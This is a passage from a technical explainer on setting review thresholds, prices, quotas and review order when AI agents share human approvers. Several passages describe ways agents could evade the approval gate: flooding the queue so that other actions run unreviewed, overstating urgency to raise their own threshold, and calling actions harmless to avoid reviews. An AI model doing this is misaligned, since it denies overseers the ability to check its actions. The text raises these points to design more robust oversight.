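At the usual pace, backlog-dependent thresholds save only $7 an hour more than a well-chosen fixed threshold. The advantage is much larger when the load changes without warning. If the agent doubles its pace, the fixed $8.80 threshold loses most of its benefit, while the backlog-dependent thresholds stay within about $5 of the best possible result without any adjustment. A company that can predict its load accurately may reasonably prefer a fixed threshold because it is simpler.

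### The marginal cost of one more deferral

Saketos and colleagues study the same decision for a language model that answers questions, with human experts available for the doubtful ones. At most one new question arrives in each round. The system observes the number of questions already waiting for the experts and the model's confidence in its new answer, then either returns the answer or defers the question.

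The system incurs a holding cost for each waiting question in each round, a review cost for each deferral, and an error cost for each wrong answer it returns. The experts clear any remaining queue after the last round, and the holding cost of those questions counts too.

Let h be the probability that answers at a given confidence level are right, and let M(b) be the marginal cost of deferral at backlog b. M(b) consists of the review cost and the added future cost, and it depends on how many rounds remain. The system should defer if

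error cost × (1 − h) > M(b)

The left side is the expected cost of returning the model's answer. This is the rule from the running example, with the marginal cost as the deferral threshold.

The last round is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the experts finish one review per round with probability 0.5, the holding cost is 1, the review cost is 2 and the error cost is 20. Each review takes two rounds on average, so clearing k questions costs

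D(k) = 2k + 2(k − 1) + … + 2 = k(k + 1)

If the system defers a question when b others are waiting, there are two equally likely outcomes:

- No review finishes in this round. The queue then holds b + 1 questions instead of b, which adds D(b + 1) − D(b) = 2(b + 1).
- One review finishes. The queue then holds b questions instead of b − 1, which adds D(b) − D(b − 1) = 2b. If b is 0, the new question itself leaves the queue at once and adds nothing, so the formula still holds.

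The average is 2b + 1. Adding the review cost of 2 gives M(b) = 2b + 3.

| Backlog | Marginal cost | The system defers answers that are less likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 85% |
| 3 | 9 | 55% |
| 6 | 15 | 25% |
| 8 | 19 | 5% |
| 9 or more | 21 or more | None |

The system defers when its accuracy is below a threshold, and that threshold falls as the marginal cost of deferral rises. Once the backlog reaches 9, a deferral costs at least 21 and an error costs 20, so the system returns even an answer that is certain to be wrong.

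No question can arrive after the last one, so 2b + 1 covers only that question's own wait. One round earlier, a deferral can also delay the final question. Suppose half of the model's answers are 90% likely to be right and the other half 50%. The marginal cost of deferring in the second-to-last round is then 3.5 instead of 3 when the queue is empty, and 6 instead of 5 when one question is waiting. When five are waiting, it stays at 13, because the queue will still be too long for the system to defer the final question.

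Saketos and colleagues prove that, in every round, the marginal cost never falls as the backlog grows. They work backwards from the end, where the cost of clearing the queue rises faster than its length, so each additional question adds at least as much cost as the one before. They then show that this remains true one round earlier, when the system chooses whichever of answering and deferring has the lower cost, and so on back to the first round. Every confidence level therefore has a cutoff backlog, below which the system defers and above which it answers.

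They also used estimated accuracies to simulate how the rule responds to slower experts. When the experts finished a review in every round, the system deferred answers less than 87.5% likely to be right, and users received right answers 99% of the time. When the experts finished a review in half of the rounds, the share of right answers was 89%. When they finished one in only a fifth of rounds, the average cutoff fell to 27% and the share of right answers to 77%. The queue averaged 0.74 questions in both of the slower cases, so a company that monitored only its length would have missed the drop from 89% to 77%.

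Lowering the threshold and accepting a longer queue can also make sense. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, the threshold falls when the AI's reliability drifts, and the queue then absorbs some of the added risk. The paper also identifies a limit on the combination of incoming work and drift, beyond which no threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

### Using the backlog as the price of a review

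Calculating the marginal cost exactly requires a forecast of incoming requests and of the reviewers' speed. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, replaced this calculation with a count of waiting items. Their method, BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay), is designed for social networks, where users post far more than reviewers can check. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

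In this model, an AI system keeps or removes each new post immediately and may also send it to human review. The AI's decision stands while the post waits. A wrong decision keeps causing harm until a reviewer reverses it or people stop viewing the post. An approval gate, by contrast, can't run a deletion provisionally and undo it after review.

Let r be the expected loss per period from the AI's decision on a post, and ℓ the post's lifetime in periods. Without review, the expected loss is rℓ. BACID sends the post to review when

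βrℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already in the queue. The weight β balances missed reviews against delay, and Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

Suppose two types of post both have a lifetime of 200 periods, so β is 1/20. If the first type has an expected loss of 0.5 per period, its weighted loss is 5, and BACID sends these posts to review as long as no more than five are waiting. If the second type has an expected loss of 0.1 per period, its weighted loss is 1 and the limit is one waiting post.

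The count Q plays the same role as the price λ under a fixed review budget, but nobody has to calculate it. When half of the reviewers are at lunch, the queue grows and the system becomes more selective. BACID needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, but it needs each type's lifetime and relative review speed. Its basic version also requires information on how harmful posts of each type tend to be.

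### What the guarantee promises

Lykouris and Weng measure regret, the loss beyond that of a benchmark. They compare BACID with letting the AI decide everything and with sending everything to people. In their example, one post arrives every period and the only reviewer finishes a review in half the periods on average. The benchmark has half the posts reviewed immediately, so its loss is rℓ/2 per period.

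With no human review, the loss is rℓ and the regret is rℓ/2. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Eventually the reviewer reaches each post only after people have stopped viewing it. Lykouris and Weng prove that this policy's regret is at least rℓ/6 over a long enough time.

The regret of both simple policies is proportional to the lifetime of posts, while BACID's guaranteed maximum regret grows roughly with the square root of the longest lifetime. If posts last 100 times as long, the simple policies' regret grows 100-fold, but BACID's maximum grows only about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy with an unchanging rule can improve on square-root growth in every case. A fixed threshold has no comparable guarantee, because in the worst case every post falls below it and the AI decides everything.

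These results describe how regret scales and don't predict any one platform's losses. The guarantee also gets weaker as the number of types grows. With thousands of types, each type's queue can be short while the total backlog is long, so an extended version combines the counts for types that take a similar time to review.

The main simulation alternated between 4,000 periods with nine reviewers on duty and 1,000 periods with two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero over 500,000 periods. Five policies that did not depend on the queue had much higher regret, which generally grew in proportion to post lifetimes.

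One of the five policies adjusted its admissions to the arrival rates and staffing in each period. All nine reviewers together could finish only 0.45 posts per period, and 0.6 arrived, so the policy admitted just enough posts on average to keep everyone busy. It probably did poorly because a long backlog builds up at 100% utilisation. The result suggests that admissions should also depend on the current queue, even when the staffing forecast is good.

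### Learning from reviewed items only

So far we have assumed that the AI's error rate is known. In practice, the system has to estimate it from human decisions, which exist only for deferred items and arrive only after those items have been through the queue.

Deciding when to defer based on the average accuracy observed so far can fail permanently. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system stops deferring answers at that level and receives no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues ran this approach 100 times on competition mathematics with a small language model. Regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs with fewer deferrals had higher regret.

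Their own algorithm, KL-PBD, replaces the average with the lowest accuracy that is still statistically plausible. It then applies the backlog-dependent rule as if that accuracy were correct. For a run of 100,000 rounds, the formula gives these values:

| Completed reviews | Answers that were right | Accuracy that KL-PBD uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 84% |

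Unfamiliar answers therefore go to experts until enough reviews have accumulated. But the system defers fewer of them when the queue is long, which limits how much it learns. Its caution also leads to unnecessary reviews. With a cutoff of 85%, KL-PBD would still defer answers whose true accuracy is 90%, even after a thousand reviews.

Lykouris and Weng also lean towards review when evidence is scarce, by using a high estimate of the loss that a review would avoid. They found that this isn't enough on its own. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system has this information only for text posts. Text posts have much longer lifetimes, so more of them qualify for review and their queue is always longer. The reviewer always takes the next post from the longer queue, so they never see a video, and the system leaves up nearly all the harmful videos.

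Their solution is a separate queue that holds at most one post, of a type that the system can't yet classify confidently. Reviewers handle this post before any other. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos without the extra queue, while with it the system soon learned that most videos were harmful.

An approval gate could have the same problem with a rare kind of action, such as changes to access permissions, if more common requests always kept the reviewer busy. Reserving a small part of the reviewer's time for unfamiliar actions would prevent this.

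### How KL-PBD performed

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on three sets of questions with known answers. The language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The error cost was 1, the review cost 0.25 and the holding cost 0.03 per round. A new question arrived every round, and the simulated expert finished a review in 35% of rounds.

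The next table shows the regret after 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best policy that knows the model's true accuracy at each confidence level. A regret of 100 is as bad as 100 extra wrong answers.

| Method | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
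| Backlog-dependent rule with average accuracy so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Backlog-dependent rule with confidence taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Fixed cutoff on confidence | 756 | 542 | 5,307 |
| KL-PBD+ without queueing costs | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

KL-PBD+ did best on all three sets. Using the model's confidence without adjustment worked acceptably in mathematics and beat the original KL-PBD on the competition problems. It failed on the medical questions, where confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 attempts agreed there, the answer was right only 79% of the time.

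The method in the last row learns in the same way as KL-PBD+ but compares the expected error cost only with the review cost of 0.25, whatever the backlog. It was competitive on grade-school maths, where the model was right 95% of the time and the queue was almost always empty. To isolate the effect of congestion, Saketos and colleagues varied the expert's speed on the medical questions, this time over 50,000 rounds:

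| Rounds in which the expert finishes a review | KL-PBD+ | KL-PBD+ without queueing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

The two methods do equally well in the last row, where no queue can form. At the slowest speed, leaving out queueing costs made regret more than 200 times as large.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of watching the backlog, because few organisations would set the cost of waiting to zero. A fairer comparison is between the two rules in the first table that treat confidence as accuracy, where the fixed cutoff had two to three times the regret of the rule that followed the backlog. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because Saketos and colleagues chose the fixed cutoff as if all confidence levels were equally common, while the other rule used the observed frequencies. In the running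 example, where both rules have correct information, net savings differ by only about 6% at a steady load.

These experiments used answer keys in place of human experts, and a random draw in each round decided whether a review finished. The results are good evidence that the algorithm works as intended when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how much it would help real reviewers.

### Why the two regrets aren't comparable

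Lykouris and Weng's benchmark uses average arrival and service rates and assumes that admitted posts never wait for review, which no real queue can achieve. The benchmark in the KL-PBD experiments instead has the same random queue and costs as the algorithm, and its only advantage is that it is given the model's accuracy.

In the running example, one agent's 20 gated actions an hour would exactly fill the reviewer's time. Under a benchmark that ignores waiting, the reviewer would therefore check them all and save $200 an hour. The backlog-dependent thresholds save $120 an hour, which is the most any policy can save with the actual queue. Their regret is $80 an hour against the benchmark that ignores waiting, but zero against the best policy for the actual queue.

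BACID's regret therefore includes losses that no method could avoid. KL-PBD's regret includes only losses from having to learn, so its regret per question can shrink towards zero over time. Saketos and colleagues prove that KL-PBD's total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. In their experiments, running ten times as many rounds multiplied total regret by 1.6 to 4.4, compared with about ten for the method that used average accuracy.

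### Agents that act in sequence

Both models treat items as independent. Answering one question doesn't change the next, and removing a post doesn't change what other users write. But an agent's actions depend on each other. If a reviewer rejects the clean-up script, the agent proposes something else. If the gate lets a faulty script run, later steps may build on the damage. Reviewing an early step can therefore be worth more than the loss it prevents at that step, and neither model includes this extra value.

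Both models also assume that new items keep arriving however long the queue gets. Agents that stop at each deferral send fewer requests as the backlog grows, so the formulas would overstate how much one more request delays later ones. They may also understate the loss from the agent's own wait, because a stalled step holds up every later step in the task.

A threshold that rises with the backlog also creates a security problem that neither model accounts for. A deletion that needs approval at 9:00 might run unreviewed at 9:30 just because other requests had piled up. An agent that kept retrying an action could get it through during a busy period, and an attacker who controlled one agent could flood the queue so that another agent's actions ran unreviewed. In the running example, the $40 script would run unreviewed once 11 requests were undecided. With these thresholds, a backlog that long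 almost never builds up by chance, but it is easy to create deliberately.

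## How thresholds shift when many agents share a few reviewers

Ordinary agents can flood the queue without an attacker if each uses a threshold that was right for one agent alone. In the running example, the best fixed threshold for a single agent is about $8.80, at which the agent sends the reviewer 8.3 requests an hour. If the company adds a second agent with the same threshold, the reviewer receives 16.6 requests an hour and the mean response time rises from 5 minutes to 18. Three agents send 25 requests an hour to a reviewer who can decide 20, so the backlog grows by five every hour.

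The right threshold is therefore higher for a group than for one agent. A threshold that also changes with the backlog would save somewhat more, but a fixed threshold shows the effect of sharing more clearly.

### The joint threshold

Let λ be the total number of requests per hour from all agents, μ the number the reviewer can decide per hour, and c the holding cost per hour. With one reviewer and the M/M/1 model, the average backlog is λ/(μ − λ), so the total holding cost per hour is

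cλ/(μ − λ)

Differentiating this with respect to λ gives the cost of slightly more deferral. The gate should keep deferring until the least valuable deferred action is worth exactly that much, so the best threshold t satisfies

t = cμ/(μ − λ)²

The number of requests in turn depends on the threshold. N agents bring 20N actions an hour to the gate, and a share e^(−t/10) of them exceeds t, so λ = 20N × e^(−t/10). Only one pair of values satisfies both equations for a given N. For four agents, the threshold is $18.90 and the request rate is 12 an hour, which happens to be the cap the manager set in the section on review budgets.

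Now suppose that each agent has its own gate, which defers an action if the value of review exceeds the cost of that request's own response time. These separate gates use

t = c/(μ − λ)

The two thresholds differ by cλ/(μ − λ)², the delay cost that a request imposes on others. This equals the request's own delay cost multiplied by the average backlog. When the average backlog is two requests, a gate that counts only the request's own wait omits two-thirds of the total delay cost.

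| Agents | Joint threshold | Joint response time | Joint net saving per hour | Separate threshold | Separate response time | Separate net saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.80 | 5.1 minutes | $113 | $6.40 | 6.4 minutes | $106 |
| 2 | $13.40 | 6.3 minutes | $179 | $10.40 | 10.4 minutes | $142 |
| 4 | $18.90 | 7.5 minutes | $258 | $15.90 | 15.9 minutes | $162 |
| 8 | $25.00 | 8.7 minutes | $345 | $22.20 | 22.2 minutes | $173 |
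| 16 | $31.40 | 9.7 minutes | $438 | $28.80 | 28.8 minutes | $179 |

Without review, 16 agents would lose $3,200 an hour. Losses and holding cost total $2,762 an hour with the joint threshold and $3,021 with separate thresholds.

For 16 agents, the two thresholds differ by only $2.60, or about 8%, yet the response time is three times as long at the lower one. The lower threshold lets through 30% more requests, which raises utilisation from 69% to 90%, where waits grow steeply. At 90% utilisation, one more request adds about $277 in delay costs, $248 of which falls on other requests, for a review worth $28.80. An administrator comparing the two thresholds would probably see no important difference.

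Separate thresholds also cap the total benefit of review. The average deferred action is worth $10 more than the threshold, and the threshold equals the request's own delay cost, so each review saves a net $10 on average. One reviewer can decide at most 20 requests an hour, so the net saving can't exceed $200 an hour, however many agents there are. With a joint threshold, the saving keeps growing as agents are added because the reviewer sees increasingly valuable requests.

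Agents may also count the delay to their own later requests but ignore everybody else's. Hassin and Haviv describe this case in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, for groups of customers where each group maximises its own total benefit. With 16 agents in the running example, this behaviour gives a threshold of $29.25, a response time of 21 minutes and a net saving of $310 an hour. The saving is much better than $179, but each agent still counts only a sixteenth of the delay its requests impose on other requests.

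### Naor's argument

The reasoning goes back to Naor (1969), *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*. Economists had argued that drivers who each pick their own fastest route don't produce the best traffic flow for everyone. Naor showed that customers who each decide whether to join a queue don't produce the best outcome for everyone either. In his model, customers arrive at random, see how many people are ahead of them, and either join or leave. Each receives the same reward for being served and loses the same amount for each hour in the queue.

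Suppose that every review is worth $30, takes three minutes on average and costs $1 a minute in delay. A self-interested agent requests a review as long as the expected delay, including the review itself, costs no more than $30, so the backlog can reach ten. Naor noticed that this limit depends on the reward, the waiting cost and the reviewer's speed, but not on how many customers arrive. This was enough to make him doubt that the limit could be best for the group, because a place in the queue matters more when many others will soon want it.

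His formula for the best limit does depend on arrivals:

| Requests arriving per hour | Limit agents choose for themselves | Best limit for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 |

At 20 requests an hour, a limit of ten yields a net benefit of $245 an hour and a limit of four yields $360. The stricter limit turns away more requests, but those it accepts wait far less.

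Naor proposed two remedies. A manager can forbid anyone to join when four requests are undecided, or charge a toll that makes the fifth place unattractive. In this example, any toll above $15 and up to $18 works. The toll isn't a loss to the group, because whoever collects it can spend it on something useful.

But whoever collects the toll may want to maximise revenue. The toll that does this is $24, which reduces the limit to two and the total benefit to $340 an hour. Naor proved that, in general, the limit that maximises toll revenue is never higher than the best limit for the group, which is never higher than the one customers choose for themselves. *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) calls this ordering his most important result.

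The argument doesn't require Poisson arrivals. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* reaches the same conclusion for any distribution of gaps between arrivals. The argument also holds when customers can't see the queue. Hassin and Haviv write the condition for that case as V′(λ) = cW + cλW′, where V is the total value of service per hour and W is the mean response time at λ requests an hour. The term cW is the customer's own delay cost, and cλW′ is the cost of the delay imposed on others.

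Naor also identified an exception in which the best policy may be to pay customers to join, because the reward depends on how many others use the service. Something similar could apply to reviews of unfamiliar actions, since the information they give the gate benefits every agent.

### How far the result depends on the example

*Rare, large losses.* If the share of actions worth more than t dollars is (1 + t/10)^(−2), the mean is still $10, but the tail is heavier than the exponential distribution's. One action in 121 is then worth more than $100, compared with one in 22,000 under the exponential.

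| Agents | Joint threshold, exponential | Joint threshold, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $18.90 | $16.40 |
| 16 | $31.40 | $37.30 |
| 100 | $48.90 | $100 |

The heavy-tailed threshold starts lower, because most actions are worth less than before, but grows much faster with the number of agents. A company that estimates the distribution from a few agents could therefore set a reasonable threshold for them and a bad one for a hundred. Separate thresholds affect waiting about as much as before. With 16 agents, the response time still triples, from 11 minutes to 32. The net saving falls less than in the exponential case, by 28% (from $1,059 an hour to $762) instead of 59%, because the reviewer still sees the few actions that matter most.

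*Agents with different risks.* Suppose eight of the 16 agents work on production systems, where the mean value of review is $15, and eight work on test systems, where it is $5. If all requests have the same holding cost and typical length, the joint threshold is still the same for everyone, about $36, because every request takes up the same scarce reviewer time. Each production agent then sends a request about every 34 minutes. Each test agent sends one about every 72 hours, so a manager might think the gate had stopped working for the test agents.

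When some requests cost less to delay than others, less urgent requests of low value can crowd out urgent ones. Hassin and Haviv describe this result by Balachandran and Schaefer for groups with an unlimited supply of requests. Suppose one kind of review is worth $10 and costs $12 an hour to delay, while a more urgent kind is worth $40 and costs $60 an hour to delay. If agents consider only their own waits, they keep submitting the less urgent kind until the response time reaches 50 minutes. The delay then costs $10 per request, so these reviews provide no net benefit. The same delay would cost $50 for an urgent request, so agents stop submitting those. Admitting only the urgent kind, at 14.5 requests an hour, would yield a net $422 an hour. Real agents have a limited supply of requests, so the effect will usually be milder.

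Doubling a review's length more than doubles the delay it causes others. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) finds that the expected delay is a quadratic function of the review's length. At the traffic of the 16-agent optimum, a one-minute review imposes about $5 of delay on others, a three-minute review $18, and a ten-minute review $87. The average over all requests is $21.70. This gives agents a strong reason to split a long script only if each part can be judged alone and the other parts turn out not to need review.

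Limiting requests also matters more when review times vary more. Hassin and Haviv report that as review times become more variable, the best number of requests falls faster than the number that results from individual choices. For 16 agents, the joint optimum has 23% fewer requests than separate thresholds produce when review times are exponentially distributed, and 29% fewer with the mixture of one-minute and 21-minute reviews from the section on waiting times.

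*Several reviewers.* Two reviewers could each look after eight of the 16 agents, or they could share one queue.

| Arrangement | Response time | Net saving per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two queues, joint threshold in each | 8.7 minutes | $690 |
| One common queue, joint threshold | 6.8 minutes | $805 |
| Two queues, separate thresholds | 22.2 minutes | $346 |
| One common queue, separate thresholds | 21.5 minutes | $371 |

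Pooling raises the net saving by $115 an hour when agents use a joint threshold that accounts for everyone's delay, but by only $25 when they use separate ones. In the second case, the shorter wait leads agents to send more requests, which use up most of the time that pooling saved. Hiring a second reviewer to work from a common queue also helps less under separate thresholds, raising the net saving by $192 an hour instead of $366.

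If reviewers work at different speeds and each has a queue, agents that pick the shortest expected wait send too much work to the faster reviewer, as Hassin and Haviv show, but the loss can be small. For example, if two reviewers can decide 20 and 10 requests an hour and 18 requests arrive each hour, the average response time is 10 minutes when agents choose for themselves and 9.5 minutes under the best division.

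The joint threshold is lower when agents stop at each deferral, because a stalled agent adds no new requests to the queue. For 16 such agents, the threshold with the lowest cost per hour of work done is about $27, compared with $31.40 for agents that keep working, and the response time is 11 minutes. If each agent counts only its own stall, the threshold falls to about $22 and the response time doubles to 22 minutes, whereas it triples for agents that keep working. But at the $22 threshold, seven of the 16 stopping agents are idle on average, compared with about three at the joint optimum.

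### Agents that share one person's attention

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) tested the same problem with agents that lack a piece of information, such as a delivery deadline. Each agent can search old records for it, ask a person all the agents share, or continue with other parts of its task.

They compared two decision rules. Under the simpler rule, each agent plans as if it had the person to itself, as it would with a threshold copied from the single-agent case. The other rule adds a "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra cost expected because two tasks share one person. When both tasks need the person and have no other work left, this price is the smaller of their delay costs per period multiplied by the expected number of periods until the person is available. If the person is available in half of all periods and the tasks have delay costs of 4 and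 1 per period, the second task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, adding these prices brought the average cost to within 0.07% of the optimum, compared with 1.24% when each agent planned alone. The worst case fell from 21% above the optimum to less than 2% above it. The advantage grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% of total cost for four tasks to 12.1% for 48. Agents that planned alone searched too little because they ignored the time that a successful search would free for others.

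The prices don't always help. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods too low an estimate of the person's availability, planning alone came closer to the optimum on average. A method that prices attention by its scarcity will set the price too high if it underestimates how much is available.

Language-model agents then carried out groups of four purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the human. When the scripted human was rarely available and searching was costly, the prices reduced the average cost by 11.2%. In the other three settings, the average reduction was 2.5% or less. The 11.2% figure comes from ten groups of tasks, and the reduction varied widely between them, but the figure is close to the 9.4% that the model predicted.

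These agents could safely search instead of asking, but an agent that needs approval can't get it by searching. The study is therefore good evidence that agents planning alone use too much of the time of a person they share, but not that an organisation can safely cut approvals by a similar amount.

Counting requests can be misleading. In one single-agent example, the chance that the person had to answer a request rose from 50% to 75% when the agent was given other work to do while it waited. Agents that keep working will tend to ask more, and they should if their requests take account of the delay to everyone else.

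### One gate for all agents

The simplest way to reach the joint optimum is to send every action through one gate with one threshold. The gate needs the total number of actions, the distribution of their values, the holding cost and the reviewers' speed. A company that runs all its agents on one platform can log most of these.

A central gate needs no internal charge. *Revenue and Social Welfare Maximization in Service Systems* (Burnetas and Economou, 2026) compares customers who decide independently with customers whose leader decides for all of them. The leader already accounts for delay within the group, so the best fee is zero, at least when it is best to turn some customers away. A higher fee would count that delay twice. In the running example, adding the $21.70 charge to a central gate for 16 agents raises the threshold from $31.40 to $34.40 and lowers the net saving from $438 to $393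 an hour.

The mistake can be larger if the review team sets its own fee to maximise income. In Burnetas and Economou's model, that fee reduces the total benefit by 18% when demand is heavy and each review is worth ten times the delay cost of its own service time.

A central gate is vulnerable to false information about the actions it compares. If one agent in 16 doubles the value it states for each review, it sends 4.2 requests an hour instead of 0.9, and the response time for all agents rises from 10 minutes to 21.

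Overstated urgency has the opposite effect on the agent's own requests, and a more dangerous one, because the gate defers fewer actions when their holding cost is higher. If an agent claims that its delays cost $5 a minute instead of $1, its threshold rises from $31.40 to about $70. It then gets a review every 56 hours instead of about every 70 minutes, so it almost escapes oversight. The agent should therefore not supply the holding cost or the risk estimate. The holding cost should come from a deadline that a person has recorded, and the risk estimate from the gate's own classifier.

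### A price per review

If several departments run their own gates, a company can instead publish a price for each review. A gate then defers an action when the value of review exceeds the price plus the cost of the request's own wait. The right price is the cost of the delay that a review imposes on others at the joint optimum, which is $11.40 for four agents and $21.70 for 16. Departments don't have to reveal anything about their actions, but whoever sets the price needs the same information as a central gate.

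*A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) points out that tolls must be calibrated exactly to the queue, the rewards and the waiting costs, but an outdated price can still help. If the company grows from four agents to 16 and leaves the price at $11.40, the response time is 18 minutes and the net saving is $357 an hour, twice what separate thresholds achieve without a price. An outdated joint threshold of $18.90 would send the reviewer 48 requests an hour. The price does better because the gates also respond to the longer wait.

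A department that collects the fees may set them too high. With 16 agents, a fee of $24.10 maximises its income and lowers the net saving only from $438 to $432. *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (Edelson and Hilderbrand, 1975) shows that when customers also differ in how much waiting costs them, the income-maximising fee can be above, equal to or below the best one.

When all agents pay the same price, they gain nothing by overstating urgency, because the price doesn't depend on what they claim. Prices can also differ by type of request without giving agents a reason to lie. Hassin and Haviv describe a proof by Bradford that customers do best to state their type honestly when the system charges each type for the delay it causes and assigns it to servers accordingly. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices with the same aim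 for users who differ in delay cost and service time.

But these results assume that whoever pays the price also bears the loss from going without service. A department that pays $21.70 for each review but doesn't pay for damage to another department's database has a reason to skip reviews. An agent trained to finish tasks cheaply might do the same by describing its actions as harmless. A price therefore works only if the department is also charged for the damage, and even then the gate should estimate the risk independently.

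Haviv and Oz (2015), in *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue*, review several alternatives that need no payments and propose new ones. Certain orders of service also make self-interested customers join at the right rate without a calibrated toll, but *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* shows that these orders must sometimes interrupt a service in progress. Interrupting a reviewer halfway through a long script would waste some of the reading.

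### A quota for each agent

A company could also give each agent a quota of reviews. At the 16-agent optimum, each would get about seven reviews in an eight-hour day. To set the quotas, the company would need to know the reviewers' capacity and the number of agents. Dividing the reviews well would also require knowing how risky each agent's work is.

Even identical agents do worse with separate quotas than with a shared one, because dangerous actions aren't spread evenly. If each agent gets seven reviews a day and uses the best moving threshold from the section on review budgets, the reviews avoid about $541 of losses an hour, before holding cost. A shared daily cap of 112 reviews would avoid $574, since an agent with more dangerous actions that day could use reviews that others didn't need.

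Equal quotas are worse still when agents differ. For the eight production agents and eight test agents described above, equal average quotas lead to thresholds of about $47 for production and $16 for testing. A $45 action on a production system then runs unreviewed while a reviewer reads a $17 test action. With the same number of reviews, a common threshold would avoid $732 an hour, compared with $586 under equal quotas.

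Once an agent's quota is fixed, it can't get more reviews by calling an action urgent. Instead, departments exaggerate how urgent their work is when they argue over next month's quotas. Agents that can start other agents can also get around the limit, because splitting one job among four agents quadruples the job's quota. To prevent this, the company would have to set quotas per job or per department rather than per agent.

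### Bidding for reviews

Bidding lets agents compete for the reviewer's time as it becomes available. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more request today, and two departments want reviews worth $40 and $25 to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The first department bids $40, wins and pays $25, which is what the second loses by going without a review. If the second department exaggerated and bid $45 to win, it would pay $40 for a review worth $25 and lose $15.

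The auctioneer needs no forecast in this example, and each bidder needs to know only the value of its own request. Pricing is harder when requests arrive continuously, because a review also delays requests that haven't been submitted, and no one can bid for them yet. The price must include an estimate of that delay, for instance as a minimum bid, and setting the minimum requires the same forecasts as a published price.

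*Multi-robot allocation of assistance from a shared uncertain operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) applies bidding to robots that can act alone or request help from one human operator, whose performance may vary with attention or skill. According to Wang and colleagues, the bidding mechanism weighs the direct benefit of the operator's help against what can be learned about the operator's performance. An approval gate has a similar trade-off, because giving a request to a new reviewer also shows how well that person judges such requests.

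If agents receive free tokens that nobody counts, each can bid the maximum for every request without losing anything, so the bids don't indicate which review matters most. If tokens are scarce, an agent can run out before its most dangerous action. The gate must then hold that action until somebody pays for its review, because the action is just as dangerous when the agent has no tokens.

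## Which request the reviewer should answer first

Thresholds, prices and quotas limit how many requests reach the reviewer, but in a busy hour several will still be waiting at once. The reviewer, or the software that displays the requests, then has to choose an order. The order affects how long each request waits but not the total reading time, so a good order can lower the holding cost without extra staff.

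### Holding cost per minute of review

The running example gives every request the same holding cost. Suppose instead that three requests with different costs are waiting when the reviewer returns from a meeting (the figures are again illustrative):

| Request, in order of arrival | Expected service time | Holding cost | Holding cost ÷ service time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up script | 12 minutes | $4 a minute | 0.33 |
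| Payment | 2 minutes | $1 a minute | 0.50 |
| Configuration fix | 3 minutes | $3 a minute | 1.00 |

A rule that Wayne Smith published in 1956 for scheduling jobs on a single machine also solves this problem. The reviewer first answers the request with the highest ratio of holding cost to expected service time.

| Order | Minutes until each decision | Total holding cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: script, payment, fix | 12, 14, 17 | $113 |
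| Highest holding cost first: script, fix, payment | 12, 15, 17 | $110 |
| Shortest first: payment, fix, script | 2, 5, 17 | $85 |
| Smith's rule: fix, payment, script | 3, 5, 17 | $82 |

The rule follows from comparing two adjacent requests in the queue, since swapping them affects no other request. Putting the fix before the payment makes the payment wait three more minutes, which costs $3, while the reverse order makes the fix wait two more minutes, which costs $6. In general, with holding costs c and service times s, request i should go before request j when cᵢsⱼ > cⱼsᵢ, or equivalently cᵢ/sᵢ > cⱼ/sⱼ. Any order that breaks this rule has two adjacent requests that could be swapped to lower the total cost.

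The value of review determines whether the gate defers an action, but it plays no part in calculating the order of requests, because a deferred action can do no damage while it waits. A script that might destroy $100,000 of records can safely go last if nobody needs its result today, so a dashboard that sorts requests by risk will often put them in the wrong order. Risk should affect the order only when the reviewer won't get to every request, and then the ranking from the section on review budgets applies.

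Queueing theorists call the same ranking the cμ rule, where c is the holding cost and μ is the number of such requests the reviewer could decide in an hour. If requests arrive at random and the reviewer finishes each review before starting another, this ranking gives the lowest average holding cost in the long run. When all requests have the same holding cost, it puts the shortest first.

The saving can be large when reviews differ greatly in length. In an earlier example, nine in ten requests took one minute to review and the rest took 21. With 16 requests arriving an hour, the average wait was 30 minutes when the reviewer took them in order of arrival. If the reviewer always takes a short request when one is waiting, short requests wait about 8 minutes and long ones about 39, and the average wait falls to 11 minutes. At $1 a minute per request, the total holding cost drops from $528 an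 hour to $225.

### What the rule needs

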